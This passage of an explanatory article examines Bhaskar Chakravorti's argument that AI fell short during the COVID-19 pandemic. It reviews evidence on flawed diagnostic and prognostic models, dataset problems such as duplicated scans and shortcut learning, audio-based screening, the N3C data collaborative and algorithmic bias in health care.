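# Bhaskar Chakravorti on why AI fell short in the COVID-19 pandemic

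## What did Chakravorti argue about AI and the pandemic?

Bhaskar Chakravorti's essay *Why AI Failed to Live Up to Its Potential During the Pandemic* appeared in Harvard Business Review in March 2022, two years into the COVID-19 pandemic. Chakravorti argued that the pandemic had been an almost ideal chance for artificial intelligence (AI) to be useful and that AI had mostly failed. He attributed the failure to bad datasets, embedded bias and discrimination, human error, and an uneven global context. He also proposed four remedies, most of which concerned how institutions and countries collect and share data.

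Chakravorti is an economist and the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School. According to the school's profile, *Bhaskar Chakravorti*, he chairs Digital Planet, a research programme on the effects of digital technologies in 125 countries, and writes regularly for newspapers and magazines. This account of his essay is based on Digital Planet's summary of the same title and on his columns.

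### What "AI" meant in 2020 and 2021

The essay came out eight months before ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November 2022, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). The AI that researchers built against COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 was mostly prediction models rather than chatbots like ChatGPT. A prediction model is a formula or program that uses data about a patient to estimate whether they have a disease or how it will develop. Diagnostic models estimate whether a patient has COVID-19 now. Prognostic models estimate what will happen next, such as whether the patient will need intensive care or die. Researchers also built forecasting models, which estimate how an outbreak will spread through a whole population.

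Researchers quickly developed many models to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course in patients. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020), Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues counted 66 models by 7 April 2020, less than a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. By the time the search for their updated review ended in February 2021, they had found 731 new models or new tests of existing ones. Of these, 125 were for diagnosis, including 75 that used medical images. The other 606 were for prognosis, nearly all for people already diagnosed with COVID-19. The reviewers excluded studies of how the disease spreads, so their count doesn't include forecasting models.

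In that count, Wynants and colleagues included rule-based scoring systems that are not AI in a strict sense, some of them little more than a sum of points. They also included deep learning, in which a program with many layers of simple computing units finds useful patterns in raw data for itself. Deep learning was most common for image data. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, examined 61 papers on chest X-rays and CT scans in detail; 37 used deep learning, 22 used older machine learning methods and two used both. Most of the X-ray programs sorted each image into COVID-19, another type of pneumonia, or normal.

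### Training data and external validation

A prediction model learns patterns from its training data, and some of those patterns may hold only for the patients in that data. Researchers can check for this problem with internal validation, which tests the model on patients from the same population. External validation is a harder test. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, define it as testing the model on new patients from a different location or time.

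A model from Wuhan shows why the distinction matters. Early in the pandemic, its developers used the records of 775 patients, 33 of whom had died, to build a formula that estimated a patient's risk of death from age, sex and five blood measurements. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Wickstrøm, Vitelli and colleagues (2021) then applied the formula to 307 hospital patients in Oslo and 1,244 in London in *Regional performance variation in external validation of four prediction models*.

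They measured success by the area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The Wuhan formula scored 0.91 on the Wuhan patients, 0.72 in Oslo and 0.64 in London.

The drop may be partly because the hospitals treated very different groups of people. About 4 per cent of the Wuhan patients died, against 10 per cent in Oslo and 27 per cent in London. Thirty-three deaths are also very few to train a model on. But Wickstrøm and colleagues tested another Wuhan model for predicting death, which used age, blood oxygen and two blood measurements, and its score fell less, from 0.89 in Wuhan to 0.87 in Oslo and 0.79 in London. This model had scored slightly lower than the first in Wuhan,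 so nobody could have identified it as the better one from the Wuhan figures.

Models also need to estimate risk accurately, as well as rank patients correctly. A doctor with one intensive care bed left may need only the ranking, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs the risk itself to be about right. Statisticians call this calibration. All four models in the study were poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted them to the local frequency of deaths and severe cases. A good result in one new hospital may not carry over to the next, so *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues for testing across many places and over time.

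### The ideal case for AI

Chakravorti starts from the premise that the pandemic was well suited to AI. Health systems had to make fast, evidence-based decisions about a disease nobody had treated before, and every country was producing datasets. In the words of Digital Planet's summary, this was "the perfect moment for AI to, literally, save the world". AI could make predictions, process large amounts of information quickly, and free up staff by automating some of their work.

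In a newspaper column at the end of 2022, available on Digital Planet's site, Chakravorti made the clinical argument more sharply. Test results took too long, and hospitals had to decide which patients to treat first. A program that could process symptoms and circumstances in seconds seemed the obvious way to help with triage.

Like Chakravorti, Derek Driggs saw the pandemic as a test of the technology. Driggs, one of the researchers behind the review of chest imaging, had built a COVID-19 tool himself, and he told MIT Technology Review (2021) that the pandemic "was a big test for AI and medicine". There were good medical reasons to try AI on chest images. The standard laboratory test was hard to get in some countries, and Roberts and colleagues noted that a chest X-ray sometimes showed abnormalities in patients whose first laboratory test was negative.

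Still, both parts of the match were weaker than they looked. The need for a quick substitute for testing was real but short-lived, at least for diagnosis. Wynants and colleagues dropped diagnostic models from the last update of their review because tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020. There were also many datasets around the world, but they did not necessarily give a model builder one that was usable. Of the 606 prognostic models and tests of models in that update, 92 per cent drew on data from a single country.

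### The verdict and the four causes

Chakravorti argued that AI had "failed in myriad, specific ways" and that these failures showed where the technology was still weak. Digital Planet's summary describes the four causes only briefly, so this section explains what each would mean for a prediction model.

Bad datasets are the most direct cause. If the training data are scarce, incomplete or wrong, the model will learn the wrong patterns, and better programming cannot fully make up for this.

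Embedded bias and discrimination refers to algorithmic bias, in which a model gives systematically worse results for some groups of people. This differs from study bias, a flaw in a study's design or analysis that makes its reported accuracy unreliable. Reviewers of medical research mean study bias when they rate a paper as having a "high risk of bias". Either kind can occur without the other. A model tested on thirty patients may treat every group alike and still have an unreliable accuracy figure, while a flawless study may show that a model works worse for women than for men.

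Human error is broader, because people take part at every stage. A radiologist can label a scan wrongly, and a programmer can test a model on the same patient data used to train it. The complex, uneven global context is broader still. Countries differ in their hospitals, record-keeping and patients, and the death rates in Wuhan, Oslo and London give some idea of how much can vary between cities.

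Few of the causes Chakravorti listed concern the learning methods themselves, although he presented the failures as weaknesses of AI. The causes lie mainly in the data that go into a model, the people who handle it and the world around it. His diagnosis is therefore fairly hopeful, because if he is right, better institutions could make the same technology succeed.

### Which remedy answers which cause

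The four remedies come in the same order as the causes, and they pair off, some more neatly than others.

The answer to bad datasets is to find new ways to assemble comprehensive ones and merge data from multiple sources. A merged dataset gives a model more cases than any one hospital can supply. The two London hospitals in the Oslo and London study recorded ten times as many deaths as the Wuhan developers had in their training data. But merging may also hide duplicates and differences between the sources.

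To address embedded bias, Chakravorti asked for more diverse data sources, which is different from asking for more data. Pooling the records of ten hospitals in one city produces a larger dataset, but it adds nobody from groups that the city lacks, and a model with few examples of a group has little information on which to base predictions about that group's members.

Of the remedies, the one for human error fits its problem least closely. It is to align incentives so that teams and systems cooperate more. Incentives will not correct a wrongly labelled scan, but they might bring in a colleague who notices it, which is roughly what Roberts and colleagues wanted when they called for clinicians and data analysts to work side by side. The same remedy also applies to bad datasets, because an institution that gains nothing from sharing its records has reason to keep them to itself.

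International rules for sharing data are the response to the uneven global context. They could improve access to data by letting records cross borders, which merging data worldwide would require anyway. They would not help a country whose hospitals have few tests or keep poor records.

### The year-end column of 2022

Chakravorti returned to the essay in the year-end column, written a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. He praised AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind that had by then predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, but used the pandemic tools as his example of what had gone wrong. He wrote that reviews of hundreds of these tools had unambiguously concluded that "they failed miserably in practical clinical settings".

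This is harsher than the essay's title, which mentions only unfulfilled potential, but it is also narrower. The essay's case for AI covered predictions, efficiency and automation in general, while the column's evidence concerns tools for making decisions about individual patients. The reviews of those tools mostly assessed published studies, not performance in hospitals. Chakravorti kept the narrower focus in *Look at AI, not ChatGPT* (2023), another column on Digital Planet's site. He called the attempts at diagnosis failures but credited AI with the first alert of the virus and with helping in the search for a vaccine.

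The column also contains a new list of remedies, which overlaps with the old one without matching it.

| Cause in the essay | Remedy in the essay | Nearest remedy in the year-end column |
|---|---|---|
| Bad datasets | Assemble comprehensive datasets and merge data from multiple sources | Break down barriers to sharing disparate datasets |
| Embedded bias and discrimination | Make data sources more diverse | Anticipate algorithmic biases and act against them in advance |
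| Human error | Align incentives so that teams and systems cooperate | Fix the incentives of people with a stake in the status quo |
| Uneven global context | Agree international rules for sharing data | Look for AI talent across the world |
| No single cause | None | Keep revising tools and learning from repeated use |

Some of the changes are in emphasis. More diverse data is one way to reduce algorithmic bias, but in the column Chakravorti calls for a wider effort to anticipate the bias before it does harm. His remark about incentives is more pointed than before, since it implies that some people benefit from the current situation. He no longer mentions international rules by name, although barriers to sharing would presumably include legal ones.

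The additions, constant iteration and repeated use, matter more. The essay's remedies all concern what happens before a model reaches a patient, while these suggest a tool that its makers keep correcting as hospitals use it. That fits what the Wuhan formula showed about moving a model from one hospital to another. But hospitals would have to use the tool while it is still unreliable, and in a pandemic patients would bear that risk.

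Chakravorti's other addition was a call to recruit AI talent from across the world, not only from Silicon Valley, similar "mega-clusters" and a handful of elite companies. He had already asked whose data the models learn from, and this proposal extended that concern to who builds them.

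## Did the AI tools fail, and what went wrong inside them?

People who call the pandemic tools a failure may mean that a tool did not work when researchers tested it, that nobody tested it properly, or that hospitals did not use it. It takes a sound test on new patients to show that a tool does not work, and information from hospitals to show whether anyone used it. Most of the published evidence supports the claim that nobody tested the tools properly, and it comes mainly from two large reviews of papers about them.

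### Most tools never had a proper test

Wynants and colleagues updated their review in The BMJ until 2022, so articles quote different totals from it. The 2021 version covered 232 models for diagnosis and prognosis. According to the journal's notice, *Update to living systematic review on prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis* (2021), the quality of new models was gradually improving, but all 232 were still at high or unclear risk of bias. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* reported that none was fit for clinical use, but that the reviewers considered two promising enough for further testing.

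"Risk of bias" here means study bias. The reviewers used a checklist called PROBAST, which covers the patients in a study, the information the model uses, the outcome it predicts and the statistical analysis. A serious flaw in any one of these areas is enough for a high rating, which means that the reported performance is probably too good, though the model may still be useful. An "unclear" rating means that the paper leaves out too much to judge.

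In the last update, Wynants and colleagues rated only the 606 prognostic entries. They put 545 of them, or 90 per cent, at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Of the 606 entries, 381 were new models and 225 were external validations of existing ones, including some scores that doctors had used before the pandemic, so the entries do not represent 606 different tools. Only seven of the new models had a low risk of bias. The other 22 low-risk entries came from one study, which tested existing models on 411 patients at a single UK centre.

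The most common problem was too few patients, which affected two thirds of the entries. Half of the studies that built a model had data on 414 people or fewer, and typically only about 74 of them had the outcome the model was meant to predict. With so few cases, a model can overfit, meaning it fits chance patterns in the sample that will not recur in other patients. Almost half the entries handled missing data badly, and 16 per cent had no internal or external validation.

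A high score could mean little. One of the earliest models used two blood measurements to identify severe illness among 105 children in hospital in China, eight of whom were severely ill. Wynants and colleagues list its score as a perfect 1.00 in their table of early models, but the developers had calculated that score on the same 105 children whose data they had used to build the model.

Better studies gave more modest results. Wynants and colleagues report the C index, which equals the AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes. Among studies at low risk of bias, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 for those that developed new models and from 0.56 to 0.78 for external validations. The lowest scores were close to 0.5, the score expected from chance, so some models did fail a fair test, though at only one centre.

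A few tools did well in reviews. Wynants and colleagues named eight promising models: four QCovid models for the general population, the PRIEST score for emergency departments, and three models for patients already in hospital. The models use information such as age, breathing rate and blood tests, and none interprets scans itself. The reviewers still wanted independent researchers to test them further. *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation*, a separate review of prognostic scores, recommended one tool for clinical use, the 4C Mortality Score. Wynants and colleagues had named that score as one of two promising models in the 2021 version of their BMJ review, but it is not among their final eight.

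### What the figure of 415 counts

The other main review covered models for reading chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts and colleagues searched for papers that appeared between 1 January and 3 October 2020 and found 2,212. Of these, 415 looked relevant from their title or abstract, and 319 remained after the reviewers read the full texts. The reviewers then checked whether each paper described its method well enough for other researchers to reproduce it, and only 61 passed. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the journal version gives 62.

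The figure 415 is the number of papers that passed an initial screening of titles and abstracts, but it is often reported as something else. MIT Technology Review described the 415 as "published tools" and reported that the reviewers had found none of them fit for clinical use. Pharmaceutical Technology described them as more than 400 deep learning models, although some of the papers used older methods.

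The reviewers did not assess most of those papers in detail. They excluded 96 after reading the full text and another 258 for poor documentation, and they stressed that excluding a paper for poor documentation was not a judgement on its quality or impact. Some of the excluded papers had appeared in leading journals, including Radiology and Cell. Still, the exclusions do not count in the tools' favour, because a hospital can hardly check a method that its developers have not properly described.

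Roberts and colleagues rated 54 of the remaining 61 papers at high risk of bias in at least one area of the PROBAST checklist, and the other seven as unclear in at least one. In 45 papers, the choice of patients alone was enough for a high rating. Developers of the best-performing types of X-ray model reported accuracies between 88 and 99 per cent, but 47 of the 61 papers had only internal validation. Thirteen papers reported external validation, but one of them used test data that included the training data.

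The reviewers judged none of the models ready for use with patients because no paper combined a reproducible description, a sound method and enough external validation to justify using the model elsewhere. Some of the models may have worked, but their developers had not shown that they did.

### Did hospitals use them?

The headline of MIT Technology Review's article continued "None of them helped", a claim about what happened in hospitals. The magazine based this partly on *Data science and AI in the age of COVID-19* (2021), a report by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI. The report brings together the views of 96 people who attended a series of workshops the institute held in late 2020. According to MIT Technology Review, their consensus was that AI tools had made little, if any, impact.

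The Alan Turing Institute's report is more positive than the magazine's account. In the executive summary, the institute credits researchers with many contributions to the UK's response, and the most consistent complaint is a lack of reliable and timely data. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes the report's conclusion that getting through the pandemic without these researchers would have been "markedly more difficult". The two accounts are compatible because the report covers data science in general, including software that monitored crowding on London's streets, while the magazine was writing about tools for diagnosing and assessing patients.

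Gilbert + Tobin's summary also describes what workshop participants thought had held researchers back. Some hospital data were unavailable early in the pandemic, and detailed local data did not reach every research group that needed them. Nobody had ever systematically collected some kinds of data, such as whether people obeyed lockdown rules. Organisations also recorded their data in different ways, which made the data hard to find, combine and check. The participants had done the work themselves, and their views help to explain the shortage of good models, but the workshops did not test any tools.

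The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which kept a record of AI and data projects during the pandemic, provides more direct evidence of how AI was used. According to Gilbert + Tobin, it concluded that outside vaccine research, AI had not played the large role many expected. Organisations relied mostly on conventional data analysis, and few took up machine learning.

Wynants and Driggs told MIT Technology Review that hospitals had already used a few of the diagnostic and prognostic tools the two had reviewed, and that private developers were marketing others. Wynants tried to find out which tools doctors were using, but some told her they were not allowed to say, and some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with suppliers. Other hospitals said they used a tool only for research, which made it hard to know how much doctors relied on it. Wynants feared that some tools had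 harmed patients. With so little information, nobody could measure any harm or rule out that a tool had helped somewhere.

### Testing a model on data it has already seen

Many of the weak studies reported excellent scores. One reason is that some developers unknowingly tested their models on images they had also used to train them.

Early in the pandemic, doctors and researchers uploaded scans to public collections, often with few checks, and the same scan could end up in several of them. Other people then combined these collections and released the result under a new name. A developer might train a model on one collection and test it on another without realising that the two shared many images. A deep learning model can memorise individual images, so it may get the repeated ones right without having learned anything about the disease.

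Roberts and colleagues called these merged datasets "Frankenstein datasets". One combined three existing collections, but whoever assembled it had not realised that one of them already contained another. The paper with the false external validation had a similar problem, because its test dataset included both of its training datasets.

Overlap can also occur within a single hospital's data. A CT scan consists of many images, or slices, and neighbouring slices from one patient look much alike. If a developer divides the slices at random, slices from the same patient will end up in both the training and test data. The reviewers therefore asked authors to state how they had kept each patient's images in only one of the two sets.

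### Shortcuts and children's scans

A model can also score well on images it wasn't trained on by relying on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

In an invented example, a developer collects 500 scans of infected patients from hospital A and 500 scans of uninfected patients from hospital B. Hospital A's scanner prints a small letter in the corner of each image, and hospital B's does not. The developer trains a model on 800 scans chosen at random and tests it on the other 200. A model that relies only on the letter will classify all 200 correctly, with an AUROC of 1. The scans contain no duplicates, and collecting ten times as many from the same two hospitals would not reveal the problem.

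The developer then takes the model to hospital C, where 50 of 100 patients are infected and no scan has the letter. The model gives all 100 patients the same low risk. It misses every infected patient, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. If only five of the 100 were infected, the model would miss all five and still be 95% accurate, so a high accuracy figure could be misleading.

A better design would use 250 infected and 250 uninfected patients from each hospital. The letter would then be equally common in both groups, and the model would have to rely on other features to tell them apart.

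At least one real study had a design much like the flawed one. In their table of early models, Wynants and colleagues describe a CT model tested on infected patients from China and uninfected patients from the United States. It scored 0.996. The model may have detected the disease, but it could have scored the same by detecting differences between Chinese and American scans.

Maguolo and colleagues showed that such differences can be enough, in an experiment that Roberts and colleagues describe. They removed the lungs from chest X-rays in public collections and trained models on what was left. The models could still identify which collection an image came from, with AUROCs between 0.92 and almost 1. They could even "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68, although the part of the image that would show pneumonia was missing.

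Driggs's group found a shortcut in its own model. MIT Technology Review reported that some patients in the model's training data were scanned standing up and others lying down. Those lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model learned to predict severe COVID-19 from a patient's position. Other models picked up on the fonts that hospitals used to label their scans. Testing at a new hospital would probably expose a model that relied on fonts. Reliance on position is harder to detect, because very sick patients lie down for scans in other hospitals too. A model that used position might pass an external validation and still only identify patients who were too ill to stand, which doctors would already know.

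The best-known shortcut arose from comparing adults with children. Many developers used a public collection of chest X-rays as examples of other kinds of pneumonia without mentioning, and in some cases without knowing, that the patients were children aged one to five. The COVID-19 scans came from adults. Roberts and colleagues found this collection in 16 of the 61 papers. Michael Roberts told the University of Cambridge that all such a model could usefully do was "to tell the difference between children and adults". In a hospital for adults, it might well classify uninfected patients as infected, because their scans would look more like those of the adults with COVID-19 in its training data than those of small children.

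Scan labels caused a further problem. In some datasets, a scan was labelled COVID-19 because a radiologist thought it looked like COVID-19. A model trained on those labels learns to copy the radiologist, including any mistakes, and then scores well when the developer tests it against the same radiologist's opinion. Driggs preferred laboratory results as labels, but a model judged against them can never appear more accurate than the laboratory test, even where it correctly detects an infection that the test missed.

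### Can AI hear COVID-19 in a cough?

Few pandemic tools were tested well enough to show that they did not work as hoped. One exception is programs meant to detect COVID-19 from the sound of a person's cough, breath or voice. They were attractive because anyone with a smartphone could have used one at home. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that they could work, 44 of them with scores above 0.90.

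Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested the idea on recordings from 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had a positive laboratory test. The volunteers coughed, exhaled sharply and read a sentence aloud. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance. When they randomly split participants into training and test groups, as earlier studies had done, their best model scored an AUROC of 0.846 on the spoken sentence.

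How people joined the study could explain much of that score. Many volunteers came through the national testing service, which most people used because they had symptoms. As a result, 96 per cent of the infected participants had symptoms, against 27 per cent of the uninfected. Asking people whether they had any symptoms would have given an AUROC of about 0.85, as good as the AI model's. A model that could detect a sore throat or a blocked nose from sound would therefore appear to detect COVID-19.

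To remove this effect, the researchers built a test group of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched by age, gender, symptoms and how they had joined the study. For every infected woman in her forties with a cough and a sore throat, for example, there was an uninfected woman of similar age with the same symptoms. The model could no longer succeed in this group by detecting symptoms, and its scores fell sharply for every type of recording.

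| Recording | AUROC with a random split | AUROC after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentence | 0.846 | 0.619 |
| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.577 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.561 |
| Sharp breaths out | 0.750 | 0.581 |

The two columns use different training groups, but that explains only a small part of the drop. With the same training group, the score for the spoken sentence still fell from 0.800 to 0.619 when the researchers tested the model on matched people. Training the model on matched people as well raised the score only to 0.635.

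The remaining 0.619 is better than chance, so the recordings may contain some trace of the infection. It could also come from differences the researchers had not measured, such as background noise or symptoms people did not report. Their attempts to separate these explanations were inconclusive.

A health service needed to know whether sound added anything to a list of symptoms. Coppock and colleagues compared the methods on a test group that resembled the general population. A model using symptoms and basic personal details scored 0.757, the sound model scored 0.733, and the two together scored 0.787. The researchers also weighed the infections each method might prevent against the unnecessary isolation it might cause. Adding sound to the questionnaire was better in some situations and worse in others. On another team's cough recordings, the questionnaire had a larger lead, scoring 0.81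 against 0.68 for sound.

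## Do the four causes explain the failure, and would the remedies work?

Bad datasets are the best supported of Chakravorti's four causes. Small samples, duplicate scans and unreliable labels account for much of what the reviewers criticised. His remedy is to merge data from multiple sources, but merging also caused some of these faults. The imaging review found that people had combined public collections carelessly. More data helps only if the people who merge it track where each record came from.

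### Merging data without losing its origin

Medical records were scattered before the pandemic began. The United States has no universal health system, and each hospital group stores electronic records to its own standards. Even two groups that use the same software often set it up differently, according to *Data quality considerations for evaluating COVID-19 treatments using real world data* (Sidky, Young and colleagues, 2023).

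Simply pooling patient records from different countries can produce misleading patterns. *Bias in algorithms of AI systems developed for COVID-19* (Delgado, de Manuel and colleagues, 2022) describes a case study in which Sáez and colleagues sorted patients in a dataset from several countries into six groups by age, severity and other illnesses. The groups made medical sense, but the two with mild disease came from China and the four with severe disease came from the Philippines. The Chinese data came mostly from patient reports and the Philippine data from a health department's tracker, so the groups may have reflected how each country recorded its cases. A model trained on these data could have learned a shortcut like the ones in the chest scans.

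The National COVID Cohort Collaborative, or N3C, was a more careful attempt. The National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), a US government research centre, set it up in 2020 to collect electronic health records from across the country in one secure database. Hospitals sent records in four formats, and N3C converted them into one, a process called harmonisation. It had combined the records of 1,926,526 patients from 34 sites by 7 December 2020, according to *The National COVID Cohort Collaborative*, and more than 9 million from 69 sites by the time of Sidky's paper. Developers of prognostic models typically had data on only a few hundred patients, but N3C came too late to help the first of them.

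Sidky and colleagues tested how much of this data a researcher could use. They planned a hypothetical study of the antiviral drug remdesivir, starting with 307,193 patients at 67 sites, and checked the records they would need. At some sites every patient had at least one recorded body temperature, and at others none did. The team dropped sites that lacked most of the vital signs, had shifted the dates in their records by more than a week, or had unusual gaps in their laboratory results. That left 15 sites with 43,462 patients, 14 per cent of the patients they started with.

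Many measurements were still missing for these patients.

| Measurement | Patients with no recorded value |
|---|---|
| Blood oxygen saturation | 10.2% |
| Body temperature | 12.4% |
| Creatinine (kidney function) | 57.2% |
| White blood cell count | 65.4% |
| C-reactive protein (inflammation) | 96.8% |
| Ferritin (iron storage, raised in inflammation) | 98.2% |

Doctors are more likely to order some tests, such as ferritin, for critically ill patients. This creates another possible shortcut, because a model could treat the mere presence of a ferritin result as a sign of severe disease.

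Even so, the test case supports Chakravorti's remedy more than it undermines it. The team still had 43,462 patients, about a hundred times as many as a typical developer, and it might have kept more sites for another research question. N3C had also recorded which site supplied each patient's data, so the team could identify and remove the weak sites, which would be impossible with a public collection of scans of unknown origin.

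N3C has since proved fragile. It went offline on 27 September 2025 because the US health department was consolidating its computer platforms, according to slides from NCATS's *N3C Community Forum* (2026). Staff backed up the data, and the platform reopened on 2 March 2026, as Case Western Reserve University's *N3C Platform has Officially Reopened* announced. The new platform had only two of the more than 190 earlier data releases, which makes it harder to repeat older studies on the same data. It had also stopped receiving new COVID-19 records.

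Hospitals' participation had declined too. Of the 96 contributors that signed the original agreement to supply COVID-19 data, 76 signed extensions, according to NCATS's *N3C Dynamic Tenants Community Forum* (2025). By July 2026 researchers had regained access to the COVID-19 data, and NCATS planned to add records on all kinds of illness, according to its *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C) Community Forum* (2026). A country that wants such a database ready for the next pandemic has to maintain it in the years between.

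### When more diverse data would not help

The best-known evidence of algorithmic bias in health care dates from before the pandemic. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied programs of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

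The program gave each patient a risk score, and those in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for the extra help. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients therefore had to be considerably sicker to get the same score, although the program did not use race as an input.

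The cause was the outcome the developers chose to predict. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained the program to predict what each patient's care would cost. It did this well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients received less care for the same level of illness. They cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a program that predicted cost accurately would underestimate their needs.

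To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

This is a serious problem for diversifying data sources as a remedy. Records from ten times as many Black patients would have shown the same low spending, and the program would have learned the same pattern more precisely. Changing the outcome the program predicted worked better. When the researchers trained new versions on the same patients, Black people made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group if the program predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent if it predicted chronic conditions.

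A COVID-19 model could have a similar flaw. Developers often trained models to predict admission to intensive care, but hospitals short of beds had to choose whom to admit. A model trained on those decisions predicts who will get a bed, which may differ from who needs one.

More diverse data would still help with other kinds of bias. A review of studies from 2015 to 2019, cited in *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, found that the data for US medical imaging models came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, and that 34 states contributed none. But *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* describes earlier research on chest X-rays in which under-representation in the training data did not fully explain differences in accuracy between racial groups. Developers therefore need to test a model separately on each group, however diverse its training data.

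### Did biased COVID-19 tools harm patients?

Researchers warned early about bias in pandemic tools but rarely measured it. Delgado and colleagues searched for articles that discussed bias in AI for contact tracing, triage or predicting patients' risk, and found 20 published between March 2020 and April 2021. Most were reviews, and only seven covered triage or risk prediction. None specifically examined gender bias.

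Leslie, Mazumder and colleagues (2021), in *Does "AI" stand for augmenting inequality in the era of covid-19 healthcare?*, explained that people with poor access to health care are less likely to appear in hospital records, so a model may miss more cases among them. COVID-19 was already killing disadvantaged people at higher rates. Most of the article concerns possible harms, but it includes one example of real use. During the pandemic, the US prison system used a program designed to predict reoffending to help decide which prisoners to release to home confinement. Earlier research had found racial bias in the program, and Leslie and colleagues argued that its use made Black prisoners more likely to remain in crowded prisons. They did not measure how many of these prisoners caught COVID-19 as a result, and the program was not a COVID-19 prediction model.

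*Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (Drukker, Armato and colleagues, 2025) later measured directly how nine models performed across groups of patients. The models were built for a competition to rate the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays. All nine did well overall, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.95 for separating moderate or severe disease from mild or none. But seven were less likely to detect moderate or severe disease in Black patients than in White patients, by more than ten percentage points. Seven were also less likely to detect it in patients under 30 than in those aged 50 to 64.

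The results depended on how the researchers measured bias. The winning model agreed with radiologists about equally well in every group, but it was worse at detecting moderate or severe disease in three of them. The runner-up had no such gap in detection, although its agreement with radiologists differed for one group. The test included only 814 patients, 137 of them Black, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they ran.

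These models were competition entries, so their errors did not affect anyone's treatment. The evidence as a whole shows a risk of harm more clearly than actual harm to patients. This is only slightly reassuring, because hospitals were secretive about the tools they used. *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics* (McKee, Rosenbacke and Stuckler, 2024) also notes that many datasets do not record ethnicity, so nobody can use them to check whether a model works worse for an ethnic minority.

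### Who tests other people's models?

Chakravorti's third cause, human error, was common. MIT Technology Review reported that the teams behind both large reviews had repeatedly seen researchers make the same basic errors. Individual carelessness is unlikely to explain why so many groups made the same mistakes. The way they worked probably encouraged the mistakes, so a remedy aimed at incentives makes sense.

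Validation is a good example. A team can publish a new model under its own name, but testing someone else's may take months and show that it works slightly less well than its developers reported. Mansmann and Ön argue in the title of their paper on validation that this work "deserves more recognition". The BMJ review contained far more new prognostic models than external validations of existing ones.

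Even a team willing to compare its model with others could find it difficult. Delgado and colleagues describe an Italian group that built a risk model for emergency departments but could not compare it objectively with the best existing models, because there was no shared dataset for testing them all.

Developers were also often far removed from the doctors they hoped to help. *Considerations, Good Practices, Risks and Pitfalls in Developing AI Solutions Against COVID-19* (Luccioni, Bullock and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the medical imaging papers it reviewed had no plan for fitting the model into a hospital's routine, and most did not try to explain to a doctor how the model reached its diagnosis. Some hospitals, however, had approved imaging tools for triage or to assist radiologists by July 2020.

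In *The Challenges of Deploying Artificial Intelligence Models in a Rapidly Evolving Pandemic*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2020) add that hospitals made little use of the models partly because the hospitals' needs kept changing. At the start of an outbreak, a hospital most needs help detecting the disease, but developers have almost no cases to learn from. By the time they have enough, the hospital may be more concerned with allocating beds and ventilators. Treatment also changed, as doctors became less inclined to put patients on ventilators early. A model trained in March to predict ventilation could therefore be wrong by the summer, even if the disease had not changed.

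Most of the proposed models were "locked", meaning their developers had made no plans to update them. Hu and colleagues wanted hospitals to monitor each model after adopting it and retrain it on local data when necessary, which requires staff and money as well as goodwill. Better incentives might shorten the delay between a new disease and a usable model, but they cannot provide data on cases that have not yet occurred. I doubt cooperation alone would have made the earliest tools work.

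Reporting standards have improved since then. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Gary Collins and colleagues published in The BMJ in 2024, sets out what a paper on a prediction model should contain. Researchers should describe where their data came from, how they handled missing values and how they chose the number of patients. They should also report performance overall and for important groups of people, explain what they did about fairness, and state whether others can obtain the data and code. Following the checklist would make many of the faults in pandemic papers easier to spot, including the comparison of adults with children.

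But a checklist cannot fix a weak study, and researchers may ignore it. An earlier version of TRIPOD came out in 2015, five years before the pandemic papers that reviewers found poorly documented. Even with the checklists and software now available, checking for algorithmic bias remains "a largely manual task", according to *Raising awareness of potential biases in medical machine learning*.

N3C tried to change the rewards for researchers. *The N3C governance ecosystem* describes individual professional recognition as a key incentive for academic researchers, and N3C's rules aimed to balance it with teamwork and fair access to the data. Validation would become an attractive way to build a career only if journals, universities and funders gave similar credit for it.

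### Why health data rarely crosses borders

Chakravorti's case for international rules starts from a real problem. Nearly all the prognostic studies in the BMJ review used data from one country, and the law is one reason. European Union law, for example, gives health data special protection and restricts the transfer of personal data outside the bloc. The owners of a dataset may also limit access to protect their intellectual property, as *Data sharing* notes in discussing long COVID research.

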